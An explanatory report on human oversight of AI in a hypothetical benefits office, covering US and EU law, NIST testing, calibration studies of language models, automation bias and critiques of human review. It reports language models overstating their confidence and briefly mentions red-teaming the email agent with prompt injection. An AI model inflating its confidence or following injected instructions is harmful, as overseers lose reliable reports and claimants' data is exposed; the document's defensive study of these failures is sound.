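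US federal agencies follow OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. As in the EU's AI Act, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight, train the people who operate the system and, where appropriate, offer those affected a human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum set an April 2026 deadline for these practices.

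OMB lets each agency decide what oversight is suitable. An agency can treat a benefit suspension differently from a safety alarm, but OMB does not tell officials whether two minutes per file is enough. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions is more specific and ties human involvement to the level of impact.

### Applying the law to the benefits office

Suppose that national law lets the benefits office lower awards automatically if it notifies the household and has a caseworker review any reduction the household objects to. The law does not authorise automated suspensions or automated decisions on new claims. Both the law and the office are hypothetical. The table shows the result for each function, assuming the provider intends the whole system for handling benefits.

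| Function | AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | GDPR Article 22 | What the office must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers general questions | Probably outside the high-risk rules if separable from the rest and limited to general information | Does not normally apply, as the system decides nothing | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI; the level of oversight is open |
| 2. Reads income from payslips | High-risk, because the figures feed decisions on awards | New claims need meaningful human involvement; figures used for reductions fall under the national law | Have a caseworker check the payslip for the 50 new claims a day; oversight of the other 750 is open |
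| 3. Lowers an award | High-risk together with function 2 | National law permits automation with safeguards | Notify households and review reductions on request; further oversight is open |
| 4. Suspends payment | High-risk | No exception applies | Have a caseworker decide before the suspension takes effect |
| 5. Reads email, opens the case file and replies | High-risk if its replies assess entitlement; otherwise depends on whether it is separable | Does not apply to routine replies, but may apply if a reply refuses a benefit | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI; keep decisions on entitlement out of automatic replies |

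The GDPR already requires a person to be involved in suspensions. A caseworker must look at the documents, with the power to reject the suspension, before that night's payment run, because by the next morning the system would have made the decision alone. The office therefore cannot wait for the AI Act's deadline.

New claims are a less obvious case because a caseworker already decides them. But when caseworkers accept the suggested income figure without checking it, the office would struggle to show that a person was meaningfully involved. The office can keep suggesting figures, but it must make sure caseworkers compare them with the payslips and can change them.

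For reductions, the office may let the system act first. The office still needs caseworkers who can reopen the calculation, including the income figure behind it, when a household objects. The national law sets only a minimum. Some households will not object, perhaps because they do not understand the notice, so the office may decide to check some unchallenged reductions too.

The two functions that answer the public need limits on what they may say. The chat window can explain the income limit for a household of four, but if someone types in their salary and asks whether they qualify, the answer starts to look like an evaluation of eligibility. The email agent comes closer to evaluating eligibility because it can open the sender's file. The office could have both refer such questions to a caseworker, which would also help the provider argue that the chat window is a separate, lower-risk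 product.

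## What test results say about the need for oversight

The law lets the benefits office decide how closely to oversee most payslip readings, the reductions that follow from them and the answers in the chat window. To decide, the office needs to know how often the system gets these wrong and whether a caseworker reviewing the case would notice the mistake.

The provider's test results are a start, but they come from other people's documents. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on testing, advises organisations to test a system in conditions similar to those they expect and to document any differences. The benefits office takes 1,000 recent payslips, has two caseworkers read each one without seeing the system's figure, and compares the results. (Its test results, like its other figures, are invented.)

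The office should test more than accuracy. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a trustworthy system is safe, protects privacy and is fair, which includes managing harmful bias. It is also valid and reliable, explainable and interpretable, secure and resilient, and accountable and transparent. People have to choose the measures and pass marks for each characteristic. If the office decides not to measure a characteristic, NIST advises recording why.

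Only some of the failures found in testing call for a person to review individual cases. Misread payslips do, because a caseworker can see the mistake. If the system makes more mistakes for one group of workers than for another, it needs an audit, because no single payslip can show the difference. Leaks, such as an email that discloses a claimant's income to a stranger, need to be prevented, because a later review can't undo the disclosure.

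### Failures visible in a single case

A valid system meets the requirements of its specific use, and a reliable one keeps doing so under given conditions for a given time. In the office's test, the system misreads the income on 30 of the 1,000 payslips, an error rate of 3%. At 800 payslips a day, that is 24 wrong figures. A caseworker with the payslip open can see each of these errors, so case review could catch them.

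The error rate is much higher among reductions than among payslips overall. Of the 750 payslips a day from households that already receive the benefit, the system misreads about 22. Suppose half of those figures are too high and each one triggers a reduction. Then 11 of the 60 daily reductions are wrong, nearly one in five, although the system reads 97% of payslips correctly. Errors are more common among reductions because the system lowers an award only when income seems to have risen, and a misreading can make it seem so. The office therefore needs a separate error rate for each function.

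Reviewers can still miss an error if they check the wrong thing. For example, the system may correctly copy a total that includes a one-off bonus, when the benefit rules exclude bonuses. A caseworker who only compares the copied total with the original will miss the error because they match. NIST recommends testing construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the concept it is meant to.

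People who ask questions in the chat window usually can't tell when an answer is wrong, because they are asking to learn the rule. The office could therefore have an employee who knows the rules check a sample of answers.

### Failures visible only across many cases

The average error rate of 3% combines two very different rates. In the test, 900 payslips come from people with one regular employer, and the system misreads 18 of them, or 2%. The other 100 come from temporary agency workers, whose payslips list several assignments at different pay rates. The system misreads 12 of those, or 12%. Because agency workers supply a tenth of the payslips, doubling their error rate to 24% would raise the average only to 4.2%.

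A caseworker who corrects an error with one agency worker's payslip sees an ordinary mistake. A higher error rate for agency workers appears only when someone counts errors by group. NIST recommends doing this for groups defined by characteristics such as race, age, gender, ability or region. If migrants are more likely to work through agencies, a system that makes more mistakes about agency workers will also make more mistakes about migrants, even if it has no information about nationality.

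Small groups need larger samples. If the office finds 12 errors in 100 payslips from agency workers, the true error rate for that group probably lies between 7% and 20% (a 95% confidence interval). If it finds 2 errors in 20, the true rate could be from about 3% to 30%, and the office could hardly tell whether the group had a problem. The office should also seek out unusual documents, such as handwritten payslips or photographs of creased ones, because a random sample may contain very few.

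Even with equal error rates, the system could still be unfair. NIST points out that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. The office could ask blind claimants to try the chat window with a screen reader.

To test accountability and transparency, the office can pick 50 past decisions and try to reconstruct from the logs what the system read, what it produced and who accepted it. NIST also advises keeping statistics on complaints and on how often staff override the system. Caseworkers decide about 1,000 new claims a month, so at an error rate of 3% they should be correcting about 30 income figures. If they correct only five, they are probably accepting most of the wrong ones. Without the test result for comparison, the office might take the low number of corrections to mean the system is accurate.

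Explainability is about how a system reached its output, and interpretability is about what the output means to the person using it. NIST advises checking whether explanations accurately describe what the system did, and testing them with users. A caseworker may notice when an explanation contradicts the payslip, but the office has to compare results with and without explanations over many cases to learn whether they help caseworkers find errors.

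### Failures that are over before anyone can react

To test privacy, the office sends the email agent 300 messages in which one claimant asks for another's details. A single disclosure is enough to require action, but finding none doesn't prove that the agent always protects claimants' details. If it gave away information in 1% of such emails, there would still be about a 5% chance that it disclosed nothing in all 300.

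Someone who reads the reply later may recognise the leak but cannot undo it. The office could hold every reply for approval, but at two minutes each, 250 replies would take more than eight of the 20 hours a day it has for checking. The office would do better to verify who sent the email and give the agent access only to that person's file, so that the agent cannot disclose anyone else's.

Security failures can be just as fast. NIST suggests red-team exercises, in which testers attack the system as an outsider might, and metrics such as how long they take to get past a safeguard. The office's testers could try prompt injection by email. If an attack works, the office should remove the permission it used. To test resilience, the office should also measure how long the system takes to return to normal.

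A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. The benefits system cannot injure anyone directly, but a household that loses its rent money may lose its home. NIST advises testing under stress and documenting the conditions in which a system fails safely. The office runs such a test by disconnecting a trial copy of the system from its document store. The copy treats every document as missing and proposes to suspend payments to 400 households that evening. Caseworkers can check ten suspensions before the payment run, but not 400. The system should stop suspending payments when it cannot reach the documents, and a daily limit on suspensions would catch other faults of this kind.

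### From test result to remedy

The table applies these tests to the benefits office.

| Characteristic | What the office tests | Warning sign | Visible in a single case? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Income figures against caseworkers' own readings | 3% of figures wrong, and nearly one reduction in five | Yes, if the reviewer has the payslip and knows the rules | Case review |
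| Safe | Behaviour during outages; time needed to stop the system | Mass suspensions, or a stop that comes after the payment run | Yes, but reviewers cannot keep up with a mass failure | Approval of suspensions, an automatic halt and a daily limit |
| Secure and resilient | Staged attacks; recovery time | Any successful attack, or a long outage | Rarely in time | Fewer permissions; a fallback for paying people |
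| Accountable and transparent | Logs, overrides and complaints | Gaps in the logs, or far fewer corrections than the error rate implies | A gap is visible, but a pattern of overrides is not | Better logs and regular audits |
| Explainable and interpretable | Caseworkers' results with and without explanations | Caseworkers accept more wrong figures when they see explanations | No | Show the original document; change or remove the explanations |
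| Privacy-enhanced | Requests for other people's data | Any disclosure | Yes, but too late once the reply has gone | Access only to the sender's file |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Error rates by group; access for disabled people | A difference too large to be chance, or people who cannot use the service | No | Audits by group, then a better reader or extra review for the affected group |

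Some test results reveal problems too serious for human oversight to correct. NIST advises organisations to set a level of risk above which they will not deploy a system. The office should set that level before it sees the results, when it has less reason to adjust the limit to fit them.

### Calibration

Case review takes less work if the office knows which cases are likely to be wrong. Many systems attach a confidence figure to each output. The figures are well calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that about 95 of every 100 payslips marked "95%" are correct. The office can check this with its 1,000 test payslips:

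| Stated confidence | Payslips | Errors expected | Errors found | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 8 | 16 | 98% |
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 14 | 93% |

The system is overconfident, because its figures imply 18 errors and the caseworkers found 30. Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each row. Here it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 percentage points. The payslips marked "99%" contain twice as many errors as the office would expect, even though this average is small.

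Calibration can be much worse for a subgroup. Suppose that 60 of the 800 payslips marked "99%" belong to agency workers and that the system misread six of those 60. It then read only 90% of the agency workers' payslips correctly, although it had marked them all "99%".

Calibration doesn't measure how well confidence scores rank correct outputs above wrong ones. A system that marked every payslip "97%" would be perfectly calibrated on this test but wouldn't help caseworkers decide which ones to open. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The office's figures give 0.64. If caseworkers checked only the 200 payslips with lower confidence, they would see 14 of the 30 errors with a fifth of the work.

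### How far to trust a language model's stated confidence

Language models can state their confidence in words or numbers, but they often overstate it. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time.

The gap was widest on hard questions. In one set, the models were given a person's sex and an age they had reached, then guessed their age at death and stated how likely the guess was to fall within a given margin. For a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% on average, when the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. A payslip reader with the same tendency would be most overconfident about the payslips that most needed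 checking.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones can do well, but a deployer cannot assume that they will. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer Google models in the test, came last at 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, although the top two scores are the same after rounding.

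A model's confidence can be useful for ranking tasks even when it is badly inflated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after checks, it predicted an average success rate of 61.7% but solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its confidence still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given a probability of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Letting the model pick the problems may have exaggerated its overconfidence, since it would tend to pick ones whose difficulty it had underestimated. Research mathematics is also very different from work on payslips, so the results may not carry over.

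Two studies of business documents are closer to the office's work, and their results are less encouraging. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), by Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC, tested two models on extracting fields such as amounts and dates from invoices and advertising orders. The models' own confidence signals had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.74. When the researchers allowed at most 10% of automatically approved fields to be wrong, they could use those signals to approve between 0.1% and 7.0% of all fields.

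Asking the same model again did not solve the problem. The researchers ran each document five times and used agreement between the runs as a confidence score, but the models often repeated the same wrong value. Checks from outside the model worked much better. The researchers combined the legibility of the text, the value's position on the page, rules such as net plus tax equalling the total, and a second model's answer. This raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.99 and let through 49% to 72% of fields at the same error limit.

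*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) found much the same with GPT-4o on invoices. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.692, while a score that combined text recognition, image quality and two different readings of the page reached 0.928. Kumar works for a software vendor and tested the score on only 267 fields. Both studies also evaluated their own methods, and they used an older model or smaller ones. One of the two models at OCBC was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst calibrated in ConfidenceBench, so a stronger model might give better confidence figures.

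The benefits office should not copy OCBC's error limit, because its system already misreads only 3% of payslips without any selection. But it can borrow the outside checks, for example by comparing each income figure with the previous month's. If its test shows that the system's confidence scores separate right readings from wrong ones, it can use them to help choose cases for review. It should also check some high-confidence payslips at random, since a systematic misreading may get a high score every time.

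### When the incoming data change

A test measures accuracy only on the kinds of documents it included. Suppose a payroll company redesigns its payslips, and 80 of the 800 that arrive each day now have the new layout. If the system misreads 20% of those and still misreads 3% of the rest, daily errors rise from 24 to about 38. The earlier test no longer reflects the system's error rate, even though the system hasn't changed. NIST uses the term "drift" for the effect of changes like this redesign.

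Confidence figures may not reveal the problem. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a paper that argues for models built on numerical data, cites evidence that models judge their own answers less well when the data shift. Scores built from outside checks can also become less accurate. When Kumar applied the invoice score to receipts without retraining, its AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.858. The score still ranked the fields fairly well, but its probabilities needed recalibrating on receipts.

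The office can watch for changes by counting unfamiliar layouts or tracking the average income figure. This may raise an alert the same day and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Caseworkers can also reread a sample of payslips, which takes longer but shows whether the change has caused more errors. NIST recommends both kinds of check and advises deciding beforehand what to do after an alert, such as sending the affected outputs to a person. Here, caseworkers would read the payroll company's payslips themselves until the system had passed a new test on them.

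### Whether explanations help reviewers

The system could explain each income figure to the caseworker, for instance by listing the payslip lines it added up. The explanation might help the caseworker find a mistake, or it might make a wrong figure more convincing.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones. Inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce that overreliance, but a wrong explanation may be consistent, so reviewers cannot count on inconsistencies to alert them to errors.

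The content of the explanation also matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked AI answers against a document. Some also saw passages retrieved from the document, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. Both aids made checking more efficient without lowering overall accuracy. But the written explanations increased people's trust, and people who saw them were worse at detecting the AI's errors. The retrieved passages made people rely on the AI less. The paper suggests that automating only the search for information is safer than also having the machine recommend a decision.

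In another experiment, explanations helped people correct an AI's mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. With only the AI's answer, participants got 48.5% of the questions right and corrected 27.5% of the AI's mistakes. With explanations from a language model, they got 72.5% right and corrected 47.5% of the mistakes, which still left more than half uncorrected. When shown the AI's probabilities instead of explanations, they got 47.0% right.

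The difference may be that readers can check some explanations without outside information. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument, so a reader can follow the explanation and find the faulty step. To check an explanation of an income figure, a caseworker has to look at the payslip. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) supports this interpretation. It proposes a measure of whether justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that improving on this measure requires suitable information from outside the model.

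Links to the source are therefore useful only if people follow them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which explanations with links reduced overreliance, although few participants inspected the sources. The office can avoid the extra click by showing the relevant part of the payslip beside the system's figure. It should show enough of the payslip for the caseworker to notice if the system has picked the wrong line.

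## How well people catch AI errors

Even with the payslip beside the system's figure, a review reduces the risk only if the caseworker notices a mistake and corrects it. About 11 of the 60 daily reductions in the benefits office are wrong. Suppose a caseworker reviews all 60 and notices 60% of the wrong ones, about seven, but leaves a third of those unchanged because changing an award needs a manager's signature. (Both shares are invented.) The review then corrects about four reductions a day, and about seven households still lose money they should have received.

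### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists analyse tasks like this with signal detection theory, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies it to people who monitor AI systems. The signal is a wrong output. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting a correct output is a false alarm. The hit rate, or detection rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches.

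Suppose every income figure arouses some suspicion in the caseworker. Wrong figures arouse more on average, but some wrong figures look normal and some right ones look odd. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so it measures how well the caseworker can tell wrong figures from right ones. Response bias is the caseworker's leaning towards accepting or rejecting, and it depends on how much suspicion they need before they reject a figure. Researchers measure it with the criterion, c. If H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate and z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve, then:

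d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means the reviewer leans towards accepting. The table shows an invented caseworker with a sensitivity of 2 who checks 1,000 figures.

| Situation | Wrong figures | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the figures are wrong; neutral criterion | 500 | 421 | 79 | 79 | 158 |
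| 3% are wrong; neutral criterion | 30 | 25 | 5 | 154 | 159 |
| 3% are wrong; criterion that minimises mistakes (c = 1.74) | 30 | 7 | 23 | 3 | 26 |

When only 3% of the figures are wrong, a neutral caseworker rejects 179 of them, and 154 of those rejections are false alarms. Most people would become less suspicious after a morning of this. By doing so they could cut their total mistakes from 159 to 26, but they would now miss 23 of the 30 wrong figures. They would be no worse at telling right from wrong, and they would be correct 97% of the time. (Someone who accepted every figure unread would also be correct 97% of the time.)

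The office should want its caseworkers to miss fewer errors, even if they make more mistakes in total, because a miss may leave a household without part of its rent, while a false alarm only means checking a payslip again. If the office wants suspicious reviewers, it has to allow time for their false alarms.

Experiments confirm that people miss more when there is less to find. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes studies of visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage. Miss rates rose from 10% to as much as 30–40% when researchers made the targets rarer, mainly because people needed more evidence before they would report a target. Professional screeners and radiologists showed a similar pattern to novices. The office's caseworkers may do better, because comparing two numbers side by side is easier than finding a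 tumour, but they have the same reason to relax when errors are rare.

A Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), gives an idea of how large the effect is in real work. It used mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists caught 61% of these cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. When other radiologists read the same images as one set, they caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Nobody had told them how common cancer was in the set, and the researchers think they gradually noticed and became more suspicious. The comparison is imperfect because the original radiologists also knew about past biopsies and reported symptoms.

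### Attempts to keep reviewers alert

Telling reviewers after each case whether they were right can worsen their performance. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which people missed more rare targets when they received such feedback. Nearly every message confirmed that there had been no target, so people learned not to expect one. In a mammography experiment, feedback that emphasised misses instead made people too ready to report cancer.

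Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several other remedies that failed to remove the effect, including forcing people to wait before answering, filming them as they searched, and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Results on having two people search separately are mixed.

Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. Detection improved when the researchers added 50 displays to the 250 real ones. All or half of the added displays contained a T, and students received feedback on them. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved more for the kind planted more often. A benefits office that planted misread totals among its payslips might therefore make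 caseworkers better at spotting misread totals, but not at noticing that a correctly copied total includes a bonus. Planting targets may also be no more effective than simpler arrangements. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve detection over having two people read each mammogram.

### Automation bias

In these experiments on rare targets, people mostly searched without a machine's advice. A reviewer of AI output usually sees an answer before forming their own, and automation bias can then make them accept it. To measure this effect, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each image came with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system,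 but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the correct rating in fewer than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital would probably tolerate.

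A more recent experiment used a commercial product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a pilot study published in July 2026, in which ten readers examined mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed they also looked slightly less closely at those images. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, the research team's own summary by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

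When the AI marked something harmless as suspicious, however, the readers did better than they did without AI, correctly clearing 39% of such images instead of 21%. The test set had only 60 cases, so the percentages are rough, but people may be better at dismissing a false warning than at finding a problem without a warning. This matters for deciding what to review. If the benefits office's system suspends a payment by mistake, a caseworker has a specific claim to check, but nothing directs the caseworker to a contradiction between two documents that the system overlooked.

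People can also accept a false warning, especially if they are inexperienced. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a test with nine readers and 20 brain scans. When the AI marked harmless features as possible aneurysms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings, but each group had only three readers.

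### Whether people and AI do better together

A reviewer can also make a good system worse by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined whether combining people with AI improves performance overall by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

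The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues reported the differences as Hedges' g, in standard deviations. The advantage over people alone was 0.64, a medium to large effect, and the loss against the better of the two was 0.23, a small one. The loss was slightly larger (0.27) for tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as a caseworker does when accepting or rejecting a suspension.

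The results depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
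| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. Someone who cannot recognise a fake review cannot tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

This gives the benefits office a reason to measure its caseworkers as well as its system. Caseworkers who know the rules on bonuses and can ring an employer may well be better at difficult payslips than the system. They are unlikely to be better at applying the fixed formula for reductions, so asking them to redo the arithmetic would add little.

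The experiments in the analysis varied widely, and in nearly all of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so they are weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of safety, because a reviewer who makes ten harmless outputs worse but prevents one eviction lowers the average and may still be worth having.

### Following advice and overriding it

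Reviewers are supposed to protect against discrimination as well as inaccuracy, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

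Participants followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, but those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. So reviewers can reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because they don't necessarily reject the biased part.

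The payments may have influenced the result, because participants earned more when the person they chose performed well and nothing for avoiding discrimination. But many real employees have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Government offices have had the same difficulty outside the laboratory. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an automated system to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get, according to GISWatch, a yearly series of reports on technology and rights. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 33% of people were in the third profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that being in this profile reduced people's chances of getting help, and that single mothers,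 disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in it.

Clerks could in theory change a person's profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that the software recorded each change and that the clerk was supposed to type a justification. Accepting the profile required no explanation. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Given this scepticism, the number of profiles clerks changed would be a poor guide to how many they thought were wrong.

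### Checking the output of language models

Most of the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues predate the wide use of language models. The newer evidence comes largely from medicine and supports their finding that relative skill matters. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access, so giving physicians the model gave them little of that advantage.

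Less expert users gain more from a model's advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. The gains shrank markedly when the model's answers were biased. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior staff and non-specialists are more likely to agree with incorrect AI output. A new caseworker may therefore benefit most from the system's suggestions but be least able to oversee them.

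Newer work mainly changes what we know about explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. That average may combine helpful and harmful effects, since the experiments in the previous section found that a language model's explanations helped people correct its errors in one task but made them worse at detecting errors in another. The review of medical education adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

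*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident prose makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. Some evidence also suggests that professionals do not simply copy what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the clinical notes of physicians whose consultations had chatbot support with those of physicians who had none, and a classifier could barely tell the notes apart. This suggests that the physicians were not adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

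Training may help too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work in which language models brought greater benefits when the physicians were also trained to use AI. But better models won't necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. If a new version of the payslip reader is wrong 0.3% of the time instead of 3%, fewer households will suffer, but caseworkers will have even less reason to expect an error in the next file.

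### The argument against relying on reviewers

Some critics conclude that requiring human oversight can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known statement of this view. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by computer, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required oversight to be "meaningful".

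Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require of them, and that officials who believe otherwise feel safe adopting systems they should have rejected or repaired. He cites automation bias as evidence, but he also shows that people override algorithms in the wrong cases. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

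Green's argument applies even when reviewers are careful. He argues that if officials expect staff to override a system often because it is inaccurate, they should improve the system or stop using it. If the system ignores something the decision requires, they should change it to include that. Adding a reviewer leaves the fault in place and makes it easier to defend.

A reviewer can also take the blame for a system's failures. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The vendors blamed the people who had used the system, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the vendors had far more influence over whether the police used such a system than the detective on the case did.

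The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator may take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A caseworker with a minute to approve each suspension is in much the same position, because their name is on a decision they had no time to make properly.

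Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval before using the algorithm. If the evidence is lacking, he thinks the agency should not build the algorithm into its decisions.

### When review has helped

Green's critics can cite cases in which reviewers caught errors. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) accepts much of the criticism but also acknowledges that operators have identified errors by automated systems. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists who read 150 mammograms distinguished cancers from healthy cases better with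 AI support than without it.

These examples and the bird photographs suggest that review works best when people are good at the task and can see something the system cannot. Green objects to assuming, without testing, that review works, and these findings do not refute him. His claim that the "vast majority" of research is unfavourable is harder to apply to a particular office, because much of that research tested people who were less accurate than the algorithm. A caseworker comparing an income figure with a clear payslip has an easier job than a judge predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime.

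Better design can also help. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, a technique known as cognitive forcing. But he doubts that design or training can fully solve the problem, since training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds of practice and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

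### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

A human decision can also be worth having even if the person makes no fewer mistakes than the machine. Suppose a household misses a deadline because the mother is in hospital. The system may correctly find that the documents are missing and that the rules allow a suspension, but a caseworker can ask what happened and use any discretion the rules leave. Green cites the argument that justice in individual cases needs human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context, but he also cites a scholar who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision.

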